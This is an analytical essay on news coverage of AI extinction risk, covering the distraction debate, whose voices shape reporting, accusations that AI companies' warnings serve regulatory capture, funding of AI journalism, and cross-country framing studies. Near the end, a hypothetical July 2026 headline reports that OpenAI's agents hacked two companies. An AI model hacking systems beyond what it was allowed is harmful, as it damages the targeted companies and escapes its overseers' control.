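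The comparison with people who saw no headlines also doesn't capture how crowding out would work. An editor with room for one AI story might run Coxon's resignation instead of an investigation into a hospital's faulty software, and readers would miss what they could have learned about the hospital. In the experiments, participants who read about extinction still knew as much about bias and unemployment as they had before. A closer test would compare them with the participants who read about immediate harm, but it would still measure the effect of five headlines in one sitting rather than months in which one subject dominates the news.

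The title *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* therefore claims more than the results support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people humanise chatbots, also interprets the experiments narrowly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that does not settle what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

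### Newspaper space

Earlier research gives good grounds for expecting some competition. In 1992 the communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu tested a "zero-sum" theory of agenda setting on the Gulf War, the recession and the American budget deficit, and found that the issues competed for public attention. But extinction and algorithmic bias might not compete in that way, because both belong to a larger subject, AI, that has been taking space from other subjects.

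Coverage after ChatGPT's release fits the second possibility better. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of AI articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of AI articles also grew more than sixfold, so the number with such a frame rose from about 50 a month before the release to about 380 after it. Unexplained references to AI's risks or dangers also became more frequent, so these figures can't show how much of the growth concerned present harm. But the growth was so large that coverage of present harm probably rose too, even as warnings about extinction became common.

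Existential risk also gets too little coverage to have displaced much reporting on present harm. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, articles describing societal harm outnumbered those describing existential risk by seven to one. If editors had replaced every article that mentioned extinction with one about present harm, most readers would barely have noticed.

September 2026 was different, and no count yet covers it. Investors' worries are one rough sign that the panic over extinction did not push data centres off the political agenda. When technology shares fell on 5 November, Reuters reported that investors were worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

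Coverage of existential risk could still displace reporting on present harms on a smaller scale. A newspaper with two technology reporters may well drop an investigation in a week when readers are preoccupied with whether AI will kill them. A researcher could test this by comparing how much the same outlets published on bias, jobs and electricity in the weeks before and after a sudden extinction story, while allowing for the overall growth of AI news.

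### Laws, grants and research

Swoboda and colleagues laid out the distraction argument as a chain of premises and found its main claims largely unsupported. Risto Uuk, one of the team, works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can easily check the reasoning. For example, talk of existential risk and investment in AI both rose in 2023, and the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both.

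Those who dispute the distraction argument rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald for evidence about attention and funding. He found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown while existential risk was in the news, and that organisations concerned with present harm kept receiving money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. These figures are reassuring but cover only a few months, and foundations often decide on grants long before they announce them. They also can't show what the League would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

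There is little evidence that attention to existential risk has crowded out regulation of present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk while signing others on deepfakes. In 2025 he signed a law on catastrophic risk in September and one on companion chatbots in October. The international summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 is a better example for critics, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

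President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 as part of a drive to remove barriers to American AI, not because of concern about extinction. So far, arguments for acceleration have done more than arguments for caution to set back people who want rules against present harm.

The best evidence for the distraction argument comes from a study in which Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm that affects society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race.

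Companies' safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do if a model becomes too dangerous, show a similar pattern. Most have triggers for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination; Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Companies use these frameworks to decide which tests to build, so an omission can affect testing for years.

But one field can overtake another without taking anything from it. The two main ethics conferences in the collection, FAccT and AIES, accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 444 in 2025, a 3.2-fold increase, compared with 2.9-fold for all ten conferences together. The researchers also assigned each paper to a single field, so a paper on both safety and discrimination could count towards only one. And their definition of safety includes interpreting models and preventing misuse, most of which has little to do with extinction.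 Silva and Oduro show that the fastest-growing field largely ignores racial harm, but not that more researchers would have studied racial harm if safety had stayed small.

### Could extinction talk help the other cause?

When Merchant was a columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, The Nation cited him for the common view that the turn to existential threats was a marketing strategy. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, published four days after Coxon's resignation, Merchant (2026) still accused the industry of "doom marketing" and told readers that AI would not exterminate them. But he added that the companies' actual conduct is bad enough that the notion of AI killing everyone "may help fuel the movement against it".

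Merchant's explanation is that, since 2023, the public had seen how AI companies behaved, felt some of the effects and learned what data centres cost. When people who already distrusted the industry heard its own staff say that its products might kill everyone, the warning confirmed their distrust. On this account, extinction talk can draw attention to present harm rather than away from it, because it brings in people who had never thought about AI companies before and who may then listen to the argument about jobs.

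Parts of the left-wing press then behaved as Merchant suggested. In *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, *Current Affairs* used the companies' warnings to question why "ruthless private companies" should have such power at all. *The Nation*, which had called the warnings a sleight of hand, published Klare's *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026), on the possible routes to human extinction.

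However, the limited evidence on mobilising people, as opposed to magazine coverage, points the other way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organisations that try to build public concern about AI, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting engagement. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to picture exponential growth, and the warnings don't connect with their own lives. Concern rose more when the messages were about losing work, damaged relationships or mental health. That research predates September 2026, when a warning about extinction reached a far larger audience, in a year when many Americans were already fighting data centres near their homes.

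## Whose voices shape the coverage, and are the companies' warnings self-serving?

Merchant's phrase "doom marketing" implies that AI companies can get their message into the news. Studies that counted whose voices appear in AI coverage found that the companies can, but these studies mostly cover years when their message was optimistic.

### Who gets to speak?

Zai and colleagues recorded who put forward each frame, or interpretation of AI, in one quality paper and one tabloid from each of four countries, such as *The Guardian* and *The Sun* in Britain. Between November 2020 and November 2022, journalists writing in their own voice supplied 62.6% of the frames, followed by businesspeople (13.4%), scientists (11.5%), experts from outside science (6.3%) and politicians (3.2%). Interest groups, ordinary citizens, soldiers and judges supplied the remaining 3%. Of the frames that did not come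 from journalists, businesspeople supplied about 36% and scientists 31%.

The figure for journalists probably makes them look more independent than they were. If a reporter rewrote a company's press release without quoting anyone, the coders would count the reporter as the speaker, although the interpretation came from the company. This may be common. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

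Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who summarised this research for the Reuters Institute, added that Canadian researchers had found much the same. Reporters in Canada covered AI more as business than as science and quoted few critics. Nielsen concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take their claims at face value. He noted that most of these studies predate the boom in generative AI.

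When sources in the newspapers Zai and colleagues studied discussed AI as humanity's salvation or ruin, businesspeople and politicians were the most likely to predict salvation. Experts from outside science, interest groups and citizens, whom the researchers grouped as "civil society", leaned towards ruin. So companies in those years could get into the newspapers without warning of doom, and other people were already talking about it.

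### What happens when only the developer speaks?

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Lilla Vicsek, Katalin Feher and Dennis Nguyen compared the sources in news articles with the articles' tone. The 208 articles were published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, and each discussed AI in its title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded whether each article put more weight on AI's benefits or its drawbacks. People from companies appeared in 155 of the articles and activists in eight.

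| Sources in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product discussed | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Most of the people with a stake were developers and sellers, but some were university researchers describing systems they were building. A professor can therefore be as partial as a salesman, though readers would not guess this from the job title.

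The difference between 71% and 12% is far too large to be chance, but the choice of sources may not have caused it. A reporter writing about a new product calls the company, and one writing about a wrongful arrest calls the victim's lawyer. The *Journal* also supplied almost half of the articles and was the most favourable of the three newspapers, with 58% of its articles stressing benefits, compared with 29% at the *Post*. Reporters can also resist their sources. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 38% of those in the *New York Times* still emphasised the costs, compared with 7% of those in the *Journal*.

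Articles that quoted former technology employees were much more critical, with 56% stressing costs and 31% benefits. Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed from its ethical AI team, was a typical source. Coxon's resignation in 2026 fit this older pattern, except that he warned of extinction, which only a few of the 208 articles mentioned. It was much more unusual for Anthropic's current staff and chief executive to agree with him. Company sources had usually been positive about AI, and many writers looked for a hidden reason for the change.

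### How could a warning about extinction pay?

Writers on the right and the left have accused AI companies of warning about extinction out of self-interest. They say the warnings can advertise the product's power, divert attention from present harm, shape regulation, and excuse a slowdown that the company needs for financial reasons.

According to the argument that the warnings are advertising, customers who hear that AI is clever enough to kill everyone will think it clever enough to run their offices. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, published in the newsletter Spitfire News, Tenbarge (2026) called apocalyptic announcements "a tried-and-true way to build market hype". This may work on some investors, but if David Sacks is right that customers avoid unpredictable models, saying that a company may lose control of its models is bad advertising.

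Tenbarge also thought the companies could use the panic to their advantage while everyone else suffered from AI's pollution, disinformation and fake nude images. The experiments and counts of coverage discussed earlier gave little sign that talk of extinction has this effect, though a company might still hope it does.

The most common accusation is *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage, for example by shutting out competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually seek regulation and that it mainly benefits them. In his view, a company that asks for rules deserves more suspicion than one that fights them.

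In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was to blame for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

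Amodei published a long rebuttal, and Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", according to Fortune (2025). Hoffman said Greylock had invested in Anthropic, so he was not neutral. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and start-up investors gain from light regulation. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a speaker, it would discredit both Hoffman and Sacks.

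Sacks has since made the accusation more specific. In September 2026 he told AI companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). After Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks replied that risk assessments and audits "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If an audit cost $10 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion would pay 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would pay half.

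This is a good argument against rules that apply to everyone, but a weaker one against rules that apply only to the largest developers. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the small companies Sacks wants to protect escape most of the burden. A threshold doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a start-up that hoped to compete with Anthropic would one day have to cross it. As VandeHei and Allen point out, many of the downloadable models that worry safety advocates are small, so an exemption for small models would cover those too.

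### Do the companies need a slowdown for financial reasons?

*The American Prospect*, a left-wing magazine unrelated to Britain's *Prospect*, suggested a different motive. A week after Coxon's resignation, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money. They called the companies' plan for a body to set their own standards "cartelization", and asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws.

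Training the next model is one of an AI company's largest expenses, and each company has to pay it because a competitor would otherwise get ahead. If all of them agreed to wait, each would save money without losing its place. A finance director who cares only about saving money could therefore want the same agreement as a sincere safety campaigner.

Doescher (2026) made a similar argument from the opposite side of politics in the conservative *Washington Examiner*. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* argued that unless Anthropic's revenue kept accelerating, the company needed AI to remain an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. A coordinated slowdown might both reduce the companies' spending, which Wimbish and Dayen suspected they wanted, and keep rivals out, which Doescher thought was Anthropic's aim.

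Anthropic's finances don't fit the theory of financial distress well. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the company had reported two profitable quarters in a row by September, and in November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A business that can raise money on those terms doesn't need an excuse to stop spending, though the high valuation also gives its owners more to protect, which is Doescher's point.

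OpenAI is harder to judge. Altman said in September that he would not take the company public that year "given everything happening with safety". He may have meant it, but a company with weak finances would have good reason to say the same, and outsiders can't tell which is the case without seeing OpenAI's accounts.

Critics can also use opposite decisions as evidence of bad faith. Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", while a cynic could say Altman's delay was about money. A theory that fits whatever the companies do is hard to test, so critics who suspect a financial motive should say in advance what sincere companies would do.

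### Alexander's reply

On 15 October the blogger Scott Alexander answered the accusations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He wrote that many debates about AI are hard to resolve but this one is easy, because all of these stories are "clearly false", and he gave three reasons.

He began with experts who don't work for the companies. Most of the researchers in the latest survey by Grace and colleagues were academics, he wrote, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Bengio is a professor, and Hinton left Google before he began campaigning. Others were willing to lose money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

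This is convincing evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but they could still exploit it, as a burglar-alarm company profits from a worry its customers already had. Alexander also says that outside experts are "just as concerned" as insiders, but he gives no comparable figures for company staff. Some of the people he cites are also closer to him than readers might realise, since he and Kokotajlo both helped write *AI 2027*.

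Alexander mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. This is a fair reminder that reassurance can be self-interested too. But Alexander's second argument, that people who held a view before it paid did not adopt it for the money, also applies to LeCun, who was dismissing the danger years before he founded that company.

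Alexander makes that argument mainly about Amodei, and the evidence for it is good. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology, Amodei met Yudkowsky and others to discuss how to handle dangerous superintelligence, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate so that they would not neglect safety in a race. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO.

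So Amodei was thinking about something like pacing when Anthropic had no market share to defend, nine years before he published his essay on it. The same argument applies to some other leaders. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

It works less well for Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that when he presented the plan for a coalition, Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. In a joint memo published in November 2026, Brockman and Altman asked for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. Brockman may have changed his mind, but his earlier reaction is not evidence of a long-held fear.

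A long-held belief also doesn't guarantee that a proposal is disinterested. Amodei could have feared superintelligence since 2013 and still, perhaps unknowingly, prefer the way of controlling it that suits his company.

Alexander's remaining reason is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events in Washington partly support him. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that the capital was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming "a monumental political liability". Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. If the companies were plotting to capture regulation, they had gained very little and annoyed the people whose help they needed. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks, a significant setback for a company racing its competitors.

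But people do attempt foolish plots, and this one may not have been so foolish, since investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion despite two months of warnings. The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than any essay, because it gave Anthropic's competitors extra time. Still, six weeks is short, and Anthropic got some credit for the delay by announcing it.

### Who should write the rules?

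VandeHei and Allen were struck that companies were "begging" for limits that most businesses have always fought, and suggested that perhaps people should believe them. But companies have asked for regulation before. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its rivals mocked the bill as the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", objecting that restrictions on advertising would protect the market leader. Anti-smoking groups also supported the bill because they thought it would save lives. The rivals and the anti-smoking groups could both be right, and people could judge the law without knowing whether Philip Morris was sincere.

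Karpf applies similar reasoning to Amodei. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and planned to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf mainly objects that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so competitors would have to change more than Anthropic. Karpf wants regulation, but thinks letting the industry shape it is a mistake. As an alternative, he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

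*The New Republic* took the same position. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

This criticism is stronger than the accusation of a plot because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Two weeks after Amodei's essay, the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. That fits Karpf's warning, since a company can leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient. Amodei's November proposals answer part of the criticism. He wants the government to have the authority to block training and releases, including Anthropic's, and wrote that only a law could make every company comply. A company that only wanted to hamper its rivals would probably not ask for that, though it might if it expected officials to rely on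 its advice.

Sacks and Karpf agree that METR may be too close to the companies to check them. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that METR lacks the staff and authority to restrain Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access at any time. Journalists who call METR "independent" should therefore say who grants it access and what Anthropic may remove from METR's reports.

### Who pays for the journalism?

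The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks reporters ask too little about the people who warn of extinction. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argues that news outlets quote the warnings without mentioning two movements behind them, effective altruism and the "rationality" community that grew up online around Yudkowsky's writing. She says reporters also rarely name the movements' largest donors: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. She advises journalists to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

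Those are good questions, and they apply to Weiss-Blatt too. Her publications include a 2024 report, *The AI Technopanic and its Effects*, from the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology. She can also go further than asking for context. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected to a documentary that placed the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she described as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky did write some, but readers also need to know that he has worked on AI risk for more than two decades.

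Nonprofit newsrooms' rules can serve as a common standard for all such money. The Examination, an investigative newsroom, accepts donations for particular topics but gives donors no right to assign, review or edit articles. It names everyone who gives $5,000 or more a year, and its board refuses donations that would create a conflict of interest. Poynter, a journalism school that takes money from companies as well as foundations, discloses gifts of $50,000 or more and says it keeps full control of its content.

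The best-known dispute about funding from AI safety donors concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as *Time*, Bloomberg and *The Guardian*. In autumn 2025 one of its fellows reported for NBC News that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofit critics. One of those critics, the Future of Life Institute, was also a Tarbell donor. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained to NBC about the reporter's funding, but not about the reporting itself, and that NBC quietly added a disclosure.

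By The Examination's standard, NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start. The omission doesn't make the story false, and OpenAI had not said it was.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that fellows and their editors have complete autonomy and that the centre never directs coverage. People at several host newsrooms told Tani the same. Tani found that the fellows had produced scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic or positive about AI. He still thought editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

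The funder's records are better evidence of the money's purpose than either side's statements. Open Philanthropy, the foundation built on Moskovitz's fortune and now called Coefficient Giving, recorded a $575,000 grant for the fellowship under its work on "growing and empowering the community" concerned with global catastrophic risks. A later copy of the record, in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, gives the amount as $999,000 after an update in February 2025. So the foundation saw the fellowship at least partly as a way to strengthen a movement. A funder with that aim can influence coverage without speaking to an editor, by choosing which reporters newsrooms can afford.

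It is less clear whether the fellows' coverage leans towards extinction. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that safety and regulation were among the 2025 fellows' most frequent topics. But the articles it describes are mostly about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry and the energy use of data centres, subjects that extinction talk is said to push aside. The review gives no counts and doesn't compare the fellows with other young reporters at the same newsrooms, so it can't show that the money changed their coverage.

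The other side of this debate has funders too. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Alexander's grant programme among Tarbell's 2024 donors, which may be relevant to readers of his reply. It also lists *Transformer*, the newsletter where Hashim and colleagues reported on Anthropic's share sale, as a Tarbell project. Readers who expect *Washington Examiner* columnists to disclose their interests should expect the same of *Transformer*, although the share-sale figure is easy to check elsewhere.

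AI companies pay news organisations much larger sums. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI in a deal that the *Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI has paid for Axios to open local newsrooms in four cities, Microsoft has sponsored a news feed at Semafor, and both have funded AI fellowships at American regional newspapers. *The New York Times* has the opposite interest, since it is suing both companies over the use of its articles.

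Most of this money buys text or technology and isn't meant to fund reporting on AI. It still gives a publisher a reason not to offend a large customer, and The Examination's rules for donors wouldn't apply to it because a licence fee is not a donation. A consistent editor would disclose the OpenAI contract beside an article about OpenAI, as NBC had to disclose Tarbell's donor.

The funding of advocacy needs the same scrutiny. Tani notes that *Politico* reported in 2023 on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" and which funded fellows working on AI in Democratic senators' offices. On the industry's side, the political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 to support candidates who favour lighter regulation, with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen's firm and Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million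 in 2026 to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so safety philanthropy can't always be separated from industry money.

News outlets also have a financial reason to publish frightening stories about AI, even if they take no money from outside donors. Weiss-Blatt cites a *Guardian* writer who said in 2023 that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best-case scenarios.

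## How does the framing differ between countries and between left and right?

English-language news outlets in different countries emphasise different dangers of AI, but researchers have found only small national differences in how often they mention existential risk. Political leaning makes a bigger difference to which harms outlets complain about. It doesn't reliably predict whether they take extinction seriously, because left-wing and right-wing outlets have published both warnings and dismissals.

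### Six countries and seven kinds of risk

The most detailed national comparison is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos. It covers American, British, Indian, Australian, Israeli and South African outlets, and uses much the same method and dates as their 27-country study. Of 178,172 articles from established news sites, they could download 31,252. Using GPT-4o, they identified a negative impact of AI in 12,385 of those. The percentages below are shares of these 12,385 articles, not of all AI news.

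GPT-4o then sorted the impacts into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. An article can count towards several domains.

| Domain (% of articles) | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
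| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human–computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

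For each domain, the researchers ran a chi-square test, which compares the number of articles in each country with the number expected if country made no difference. They found statistically significant differences in every domain except privacy and security. The result for human–computer interaction was barely significant (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence given that they ran seven tests.

The test treats every article as separate evidence about a country, but in the smaller samples one or two outlets supplied most of the articles. *The Jerusalem Post* published 71% of the Israeli articles and the *Daily Maverick* 72% of the South African ones, while *The Times of India* and NDTV together published 76% of the Indian ones. The finding that Israeli outlets write the least about jobs, inequality and the environment therefore mostly reflects *The Jerusalem Post*'s coverage. Allaham and his co-authors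 suggest that debates about the legacy of apartheid may explain South Africa's high figure for discrimination. That is plausible, but the figure could also be high because a couple of *Daily Maverick* reporters were interested in the subject.

### Where does the study count extinction?

None of the seven domains is about extinction. The closest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which includes AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones and AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm. But it also includes unreliable software, models whose decisions nobody can explain, and the rights of AI systems that might be sentient. The domain would therefore cover both articles about machines seizing power and articles about a chatbot that makes arithmetic mistakes.

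Some existential dangers belong in other domains. People gradually handing their important decisions to machines counts as human–computer interaction, a reckless race between AI developers as socioeconomic harm, and using AI to build biological weapons as malicious use.

The differences between countries in the safety domain come mainly from India and Australia, which fall well below the average and, based on the published counts, account for about four fifths of the chi-square statistic. The other four countries range from 18.4% to 21.4%, and chance could easily explain the gaps between them, including Israel's lead.

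GPT-4o classified this domain perfectly in a test on 300 impacts that the researchers had sorted by hand. However, the instructions in the appendix don't match the study, so readers can't check what the model was told to look for. They list 32 categories from the team's other classification, including the faulty definition of existential threats that also appears in the 27-country study. If GPT-4o used the Repository's narrower subcategories, as the researchers say, they could still publish separate figures for AI that pursues its own goals, which would be much more useful here than the total for the domain.

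### Which regions mention existential risk most?

In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues included existential risk as a category and found it in 9.0% of the European articles that described a negative impact, compared with 6.7% of the North American ones. The Middle East was level with Europe, and Africa had the lowest share.

These regional names are misleading. Britain and Ireland supplied 87% of the European AI articles that the researchers downloaded, Israel 92% of the Middle Eastern ones and the United States 91% of the North American ones. The comparison between Europe and North America therefore mainly compares British and Irish outlets with American ones, and the European figure does not reflect how French or Polish newspapers cover extinction.

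In one study, American outlets score slightly higher than British ones on the safety domain, while in the other, North America scores lower than Europe on existential risk. Both results could be right, because American outlets may write more about faulty products, which count only towards the safety domain, while British and Irish outlets may write more about extinction. South Africa similarly has an ordinary safety score, although Africa as a whole mentions existential risk least.

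The regions were more alike than different. Societal harm ranked first in every region, and legal and rights-related harm ranked second. Allaham and colleagues suggest that technology companies' influence and shared ideas of what counts as news may make coverage in English-language outlets more similar. Historical ties to Britain, they add, may affect how outlets in former colonies view AI, which is another reason not to assume that news in other languages follows the same pattern.

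### The AI anxiety index

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) covers newspapers in other languages as well as English. It analyses 1,682 headlines about AI from June 2022 to May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The headlines came from one national and one regional newspaper in each of Britain, the United States, France, Germany and Spain.

Their "AI anxiety" index is meant to detect coverage that presents AI as a kind of alien, independent of the people who make it. They measured nine features of each headline. Software checked, for example, whether AI was the grammatical subject and counted the words that suggested the future or uncertainty. The researchers decided by hand whether the verb described a human action. GPT-4o checked whether the headline presented AI as dehumanising people, escaping their control, making them obsolete or being used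 for crimes such as theft. Headlines also scored higher if they were easy to read, addressed the reader with pronouns, or named few particular people and places.

Sanguinetti and Palomo then used principal component analysis, which combines measures that tend to rise and fall together into a few summary scores. They added three such scores and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 10.

*Manchester Evening News* had the highest average score on Sanguinetti and Palomo's index, followed by *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Le Monde* and the Spanish regional newspaper *La Voz de Galicia* had the lowest. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that AI coverage is more sensational in English-speaking countries, but the index may partly measure language and house style. *The Guardian* often phrases headlines as questions, which raises its score even when the subject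 is harmless. Nationality alone also doesn't explain the French results, since the regional *Ouest France* came fourth and *Le Monde* was near the bottom.

The nine features also don't measure the same thing very consistently. Their McDonald's omega, a common measure of this consistency, was 0.587, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 10.6% overall. It fell by 6.8% in the national newspapers but rose by 61.4% in the regional ones, which Sanguinetti and Palomo call their most striking finding. Much of the regional rise may come from a change in the mix of newspapers. Judging by their growth figures, *La Voz de Galicia*, the calmest of the ten, published about three quarters of the regional headlines before the release and only about a third afterwards, so the regional average would have risen even if no newspaper had changed its style. Even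 before ChatGPT, *La Voz* often covered AI through local people and projects. Sanguinetti and Palomo reasonably conclude that experience of the subject matters more than a newspaper's prestige.

A more basic problem is that the index can show that one newspaper sounds more alarming than another about existential risk, but not that it is exaggerating. Sanguinetti and Palomo define AI anxiety as a mistaken idea of what AI is. Their example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that an "alien intelligence" might destroy civilisation, so they assume the warning is wrong. A headline in July 2026 saying that OpenAI's agents had hacked two companies would have scored highly because it made AI the subject of a verb normally used for people, even though it would have been accurate.

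### The same drama in three countries

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João C. Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found more similarity than difference between the newspapers. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as unavoidable but its course as uncertain.

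Magalhães and Smit call this kind of coverage "mediated technological drama". In their metaphor, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the technology on a public stage, and journalists both act in the drama and narrate it. A reporter who asks a minister how the country will prepare for superintelligence has already helped to establish the idea that superintelligence is coming. Counting hopeful and fearful articles would not reveal this effect, because both kinds can treat AI as unstoppable.

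Presenting AI as inevitable makes a ban look pointless and leaves only speed and supervision to discuss. Magalhães argues that journalists who did this ended up serving the interests of large technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Reporters can still include the accelerationist argument that AI is hard to stop by presenting it as a disputed claim and quoting someone who disagrees.

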